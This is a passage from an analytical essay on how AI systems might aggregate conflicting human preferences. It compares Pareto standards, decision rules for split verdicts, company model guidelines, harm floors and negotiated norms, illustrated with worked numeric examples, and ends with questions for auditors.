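Cederborg goes further and claims that for an ordinary person, a powerful AI without this feature would be worse than extinction in expectation. He argues that if Steve has no influence over the AI's goals for him, he has no reason to expect it to help rather than hurt him. This claim seems too strong. Most people are indifferent or mildly kind towards strangers, so the outcome depends on whether the procedure amplifies the hostile preferences, as the random dictator did. But an AI's designers could easily miss a flaw like that, and Steve would be safer if he had a say in those goals.

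Even with the rule, Y is not a Pareto improvement when all of Carl's preferences count, because he still loses 1 by his own account. The rule also doesn't help with the temple, which can't approve or refuse anything. Cederborg describes the feature as necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and accepts that many borderline cases would be arbitrary. Bob's case is one of these, since he could say that his objection has nothing to do with Dave and that he only wants to prevent an unethical AI from controlling the world. He keeps his veto if the system accepts this. Dave can have the objection excluded if the system decides it is really about him, but then the designer has to judge what Bob's objection is about.

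## Reaching a verdict when the standards disagree

Whoever builds an AI system has to decide how it should act when a change, such as X or Y, passes the Pareto test under one standard and fails it under another. In the table below, we assume that Ben, after thinking about it, sides with the self who plans ahead, and that Carl decides he is right to resent Dana.

| | Expressed | Informed | Reflective | Reflective, spite removed |
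|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: Ana | +7 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| X: Ben | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| X: Carl | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| X: Dana | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| X: Pareto test | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Y: Ana | −3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Y: Ben | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Y: Carl | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Y: Dana | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Y: Pareto test | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Change X is a Pareto improvement only when judged by expressed preferences. Change Y is one only after the system has corrected Ana's beliefs, followed Ben's plans and ignored Carl's spite. A developer who could choose the standard after seeing the results could therefore call either change a Pareto improvement.

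A robust improvement is a Pareto improvement under every standard still considered reasonable. If V_i^s(x) is the value of change x to person i under standard s, then V_i^s(x) ≥ 0 for every person and every such standard, and somebody gains under each standard. Neither X nor Y qualifies. A follower of Sugden could make X qualify by rejecting every standard except the expressed one, and someone confident in all three corrections could make Y qualify by rejecting the other standards. Whether a change counts as robust therefore depends on which standards have already been judged reasonable.

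### Four rules for split verdicts

Under the most cautious rule, the system can make a change only if it passes every standard, which rules out both X and Y. This protects Ana and Ben from X, but it also gives up Y, which would benefit all four people if the corrections are sound. Anyone who wants to block a change also only has to get one standard that it fails added to the list.

But the rule also gives a developer a reason to improve the change instead of arguing about the standard. Suppose Dana pays Carl 1 unit and promises to pay Ana 8 units if Y harms her, while Ben receives 1.2 units of his later benefit early, as in the interest-free loan. If Carl and Dana accept the 5% estimate of harm, Dana expects her promise to cost 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 units. As with Dana's earlier payment to Carl, this assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone.

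| Person | What changes | Expressed | Informed | Reflective | Reflective, spite removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Loses only 2 if harmed, instead of 10 | +1 | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Ben | Gets part of the benefit early | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1 | +1 |
| Carl | Receives 1 from Dana | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +3 |
| Dana | Pays Carl and insures Ana | +4.6 | +4.6 | +4.6 | +4.6 |

The redesigned Y is a robust improvement, and the system can carry it out without overruling anyone. But it rewards Carl for his resentment, and the loan might weaken Ben's rule against borrowing. Although the change leaves nobody worse off in expectation, Dana ends up with 6 − 1 − 8 = −3 if Y does harm Ana.

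A second rule ranks the standards and follows the highest one that gives a clear verdict. If expressed preferences come first, the system carries out X. If reflective preferences without spite come first, it carries out Y over the objections of Ana, Ben and Carl. This order misses few benefits when the system's estimates are accurate, but Y depends on three separate corrections. If each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. A company that profits from Y would also have a reason to bias those estimates.

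A third possibility is a one-way rule, under which an expressed refusal always blocks a change and corrected preferences can only add reasons against acting. The system would reject X because of the corrections to Ana and Ben, and Y because three people refuse it. Requiring every standard to agree gives the same verdicts, but the two rules differ when a correction is inconclusive. Suppose X affected only Ana, and expert estimates of its chance of working fell on both sides of her 20% break-even point. The system couldn't act if every standard had to agree, but it could under the one-way rule, because she has agreed and nobody has shown that she would lose.

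The main attraction of the one-way rule is that a company can't turn a refusal into consent by distorting the corrections. The company could still flatter or pressure people into agreeing. The rule is also paternalistic in one direction, since it would deny Ana something she wants when the evidence is clear. A developer could soften this by letting her insist once she has heard the evidence.

### Informing people and asking again

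Under the fourth rule, the system tells people what it knows and then accepts their answers. It shows Ana the evidence that X has a 10% chance of working and Y has a 5% chance of doing harm. If she believes both figures, she refuses X and agrees to Y.

But suppose she is only partly convinced, and gives the evidence and her earlier estimates equal weight. She then puts X's chance of working at 50% and Y's chance of harm at 27.5%. X is still worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = +3 to her, and Y is worth 2 − 0.275 × 10 = −0.75, so neither answer changes. She would have to give the evidence more than two-thirds of the weight to accept Y, and more than seven-eighths to refuse X.

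If Ana still refuses Y, the system can learn why by offering her Dana's insurance. She will accept it if she refused only because she overestimates the risk. But if she agrees that the risk is 5% and dreads the harm so much that she values it at −100, Y is worth 2 − 0.05 × 92 = −2.6 to her even with the insurance, and she will refuse again. The system should then conclude that her objection comes from what she values, and not try to change it.

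Ben needs to be asked earlier rather than given more information. A week ahead, he values Y at +0.5 and X at −1, so the system can offer to help him keep to those judgements. He might hand over a deposit of 0.6 that he gets back only if he goes through with Y. On the day, going ahead is worth −0.5 to him and backing out costs 0.6, so he goes ahead. The deposit is small enough that he can still back out if he learns something new. For example, if the immediate cost of Y turned out to be 4 instead of 2, going ahead would be worth −4 + 0.5 × 3 = −2.5, and he would sensibly give up the deposit. A similar deposit, lost if he accepted X, would protect him from accepting it.

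*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to bring his immediate actions into line with his higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for him. The paper would also let people choose a system that simply follows instructions. Therefore, if Ben declines the deposit, the system should ask him again on the day and accept his answer. Consent of this kind works well for one person's habits, but when Dana's gain depends on Ben's decision, she has an interest in which goals he is encouraged to adopt.

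Asking Carl again achieves nothing, because he already knows the facts. Y therefore remains blocked unless Dana pays him.

The fourth rule is hard to satisfy in large groups. If each person has a 95% chance of agreeing after seeing the evidence, the chance that 100 people all agree is about 0.6%, assuming they decide independently. A system could also pressure people into agreeing by asking repeatedly. If someone who objects has a 10% chance of giving in each time the system asks, she has a 65% chance of giving in by the tenth request. The system should therefore ask again only when it has new evidence or a new offer, and keep a record of every request.

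| Rule | X | Y | Missed benefits | Paternalism | Opening for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every standard must agree | Rejected | Rejected | Many | Refuses people things they want | Adding a standard to block a change |
| Ranking, with reflection without spite first | Rejected | Carried out | Few, if the estimates are right | Overrules refusals as well as requests | Biasing the estimates |
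| One-way rule | Rejected | Rejected | Many, but fewer when corrections are inconclusive | Refuses people things they want | Flattery or pressure to obtain consent |
| Inform and ask again | Rejected if Ana or Ben is persuaded | Rejected unless Carl is paid | More as the group grows | Little | Selective evidence and repeated requests |

When a system can reach everyone affected, informing them and asking again seems the best of the four approaches. When it can't, the one-way rule is safer than a ranking, but young children and others who can't speak for themselves have no expressed refusal to protect them, so somebody has to be appointed to refuse on their behalf.

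### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies already instruct their models on how to treat people whose requests conflict with their own interests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported in January that Anthropic was replacing the document that shapes its chatbot's behaviour. *Claude’s Constitution* is written mainly for Claude to read, and Anthropic uses it in training.

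Anthropic wants Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally, and to the final goals behind them. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Claude should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing. But it should not assume too much about what users "really" want, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

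Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its disagreement but should still try to fix it that way. This resembles the rule of informing people and accepting their answer.

Anthropic's guidance on reliance uses the reflective standard. Claude should not encourage people to depend on it unless they "would endorse on reflection" doing so. Relying on Claude for code is fine for a person who doesn't want to learn to write it, but may not be for someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills. Claude would infer the second person's considered view largely from what she told it, which is much less ambitious than simulating years of thought.

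OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public framework for how its models should behave. Its central idea is a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A small set of hard rules can't be overridden. Most other guidance consists of defaults, which apply until a user or developer asks for something else. Users can change the tone of an answer implicitly, but they must explicitly ask the model to depart from defaults such as truthfulness.

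OpenAI gives autonomy as a reason for this design. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own, because a model that chose which instructions to obey by its view of the social good would make OpenAI the judge of moral questions for everyone. The company has also committed to optimising answers for users' long-term benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that, among other changes, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Ana's expressed preferences differ from her informed ones because of such premises.

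Neither company is describing a Pareto rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply it without first demanding an ethical justification, although such a company would leave some customers worse off. Anthropic says that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. If Dana used Claude to bargain with Carl, Claude would presumably try to keep his payment low.

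Anthropic also hopes that people will leave their conversations with Claude "feeling better off". This hope covers only users, and they can feel better off after flattery that harms them, though the constitution also rejects flattery. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended, so these texts are evidence of what the companies want, not of how users fare.

In its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, but thinks clear rules make most sense when errors would be very harmful, when judgement may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give others an incentive to manipulate the system. These conditions rarely hold when an assistant helps one user with an essay, but all three hold when a system acts on its own estimates of what millions of people would want.

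### Allowing a limited amount of harm

One way to relax the strict Pareto test is to let a system harm people up to a stated limit. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer could calculate the best model under such a limit.

They start with questions that each have two possible answers, A and B, and describe every answer by a list of features. Each person gives each feature a weight, so the difference in features between A and B determines how much she prefers one to the other. If d_n(z) is person n's preference for A over B on question z, and the model chooses A with probability p(z), her welfare is

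U_n = average over questions of (p(z) − ½) × d_n(z).

The ½ sets the baseline as a coin toss between the two answers. The same probabilities also determine the model's average effect on each feature, which the researchers call its impact. The impact is a short list of numbers, however many parameters the model has, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers. The developer can therefore use standard linear programming to look for the impact that gives the highest total welfare while keeping every U_n above a floor b_n.

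For example, suppose a model answers two questions of different kinds for three users. The columns on the right show each user's total gain over the coin toss under three floors.

| User | Preference for A on question 1 | Preference for A on question 2 | No floor | Floor of 0 | Floor of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | +3 | +1.33 | +2.17 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | +3 | +1.33 | +2.17 |
| Third | −6 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
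| Total | | | 4 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Chance of A on question 1 | | | 100% | 67% | 83% |

All three prefer A on question 2, so the model always chooses it there. On question 1 it compromises by varying its answers. A floor of 0 means that nobody is worse off than with the coin toss, which is a Pareto condition with an unusual baseline. A floor of −1 allows the third user to lose something so that the others can gain more. The case for allowing this gets stronger as the group grows. With 1,000 users like the first, a floor of 0 would leave them about 1,667 worse off in total to prevent the third user from losing 2.

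Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effect of floors using four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. They estimated each person's preferences from their choices and worked out how each person would fare under different methods. In the language-model data, which covered 2,387 people, some people would be worse off than with random choice if the developer maximised total welfare without a floor, trained on pooled ratings or used a random dictatorship. A floor guaranteed everyone a minimum, but average welfare declined as the floor rose. Most of this decline came from protecting a small number of people.

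The floor held because the researchers built it into the calculation, so the informative result is how much had to be given up to meet it. They did not train a chatbot with these limits and observe the effects on its users.

They also found that if training and deployment involve the same mix of questions, a model trained in the ordinary way, on pooled ratings, has the same average impact as a random dictator, which picks a rater at random for each question and copies that person's choice. This is much less dangerous than letting a random person decide the future of the world, because each choice is only between two prepared answers. But a developer who pools ratings has already adopted a rule for distributing losses, perhaps without noticing.

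In another version, each person accepts a loss up to a limit proportional to the benefit to society. If γ is her degree of public spirit, from 0 to 1, her loss times (1 − γ) must not exceed γ times the average gain. A loss of 1 when the average gain is 0.25 is allowed only if γ is at least 0.8. With γ at 0, the rule again forbids any loss relative to the chosen baseline. Because the developer sets γ, a person who never volunteered could reasonably object to a system that treats her as public-spirited, even though people may well be willing to make such sacrifices.

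The guarantees depend on the features, because an answer can harm someone in a way that no feature captures and still leave her measured welfare above the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that a developer may not know which questions the model will face. Since they estimate preferences from people's choices between answers, the floor protects expressed preferences and would let a model flatter users who like flattery.

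Floors can also reward exaggeration. In the example, if the third user claimed that her preference against A on question 1 was 9 instead of 6, a floor of 0 would reduce the chance of A to 61%. By her true preferences, she would then gain 0.33 instead of 0, and the others would be worse off than if she had told the truth. Floors for groups can also hide individual losses. If nine members gain 1 each and the tenth loses 5, the group gains an average of 0.4 and passes a floor of 0.

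Wojtowicz and colleagues say that whoever sets the floors holds power over everyone else, and they leave open who that should be. Their method improves on pooled ratings by making the trade-off visible. But it gives up the Pareto test's simplest guarantee, that no one is made worse off, because under a floor of −1 the third user cannot veto the loss.

### Agreeing on norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues depart further from the Pareto test by proposing negotiated norms for AI systems. They envisage many systems with different standards, rather than one powerful system that tries to satisfy humanity's combined preferences. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant, while a system with a narrower job would follow norms specific to that job.

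Preferences are arguably a poor target because people form them from their reasons and values, and change them with time and context. A system that only adds up what people say they want can also miss their judgements about which norms should apply. For example, a nurse may want the early shift for herself and still think that the hospital should share early shifts equally.

Suppose the nurses, patients and managers of a hospital agree that its scheduling system must give two weeks' notice, share night shifts equally and let anyone appeal. The system then no longer has to show that every change to the rota benefits every nurse. If each change gives a nurse a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of losing 5, her expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3. All the nurses therefore have a reason to accept the arrangement, even though about one in ten loses each time. The strict Pareto test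 would almost always block such a change once the losers were known.

This seems a more realistic way to run a hospital. But the problem of choosing a standard comes up again when the nurses decide whether to accept the norms. If a nurse agrees only because she has misjudged how often she will lose, an informed version of her would refuse. Under a Pareto rule, someone would then have to decide whether the actual nurse or the informed version has the veto over the norms.

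Bargaining power also affects what people agree to. A nurse who can't afford to lose her job may agree to norms she would reject if she had an alternative, so her agreement partly reflects an unfair starting point. An agreement can also harm people outside the negotiation. A delivery company and its customers might agree on norms that send heavy traffic past a school whose pupils nobody consulted.

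Negotiations can also fail, leaving the parties to keep the status quo, vote or let someone impose a rule, each of which favours somebody. Some of Cederborg's examples would defeat negotiation as well as a Pareto rule, because there is no norm about punishing heretics that both Bob and Dave could accept. Having many limited systems avoids part of that conflict, but only if none becomes powerful enough to decide the matter for everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their arguments as a research agenda and don't claim to have proved any of them. Their proposal is most convincing for systems with a definite job, where the people affected can meet and revise the norms.

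### Questions for an auditor

If a company claims that its AI system left nobody worse off, an auditor should ask the following questions.

1. What is the comparison? The company should name the baseline and show that it chose it before seeing the results. The nurse's 2% pay rise was a gain by one baseline and a loss by another.

2. Who counted? The auditor needs a list of the people affected, including those who never used the system. If the company measured groups, the auditor should ask for the results of individuals within them.

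3. What did "worse off" mean, and would another standard give a different answer? The company should report all four verdicts on a change like Y, not just the favourable one.

4. Whose objections did the system set aside? For Y, an honest report would say that three of the four people objected, and would give the reason for overruling each one. Ana, Ben and Carl should be able to see and dispute what it says about them.

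5. Did the system change what people wanted? If Carl stopped objecting after months of conversation with it, the auditor should ask to see those conversations and how he felt before they began.

6. Was the claim about forecasts or outcomes? The redesigned Y benefits everyone in expectation, but Dana ends up 3 units worse off if it harms Ana. A company that promised only an expected gain should say so, and should publish how many people actually lost.

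7. How hard did anyone look for losers? If an auditor interviews 300 people at random and finds none who lost, it is still quite possible that almost 1% of those affected did. With a million people affected, that could be nearly 10,000 losers.

8. How wrong could the estimates be before the verdict changed? The company should give this margin for each person, like Ana's 20%, along with the system's record of past forecasts.

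9. Who benefited from a favourable verdict, and did they also choose the standard? If the same company made the change, estimated people's preferences and set the limits on harm, someone independent should repeat the estimates.

10. What can a person do if she says that she is worse off? She should be able to reach someone with the power to reverse the change or compensate her, and that person should not be able to dismiss her complaint merely by citing the system's estimate of what she would want.
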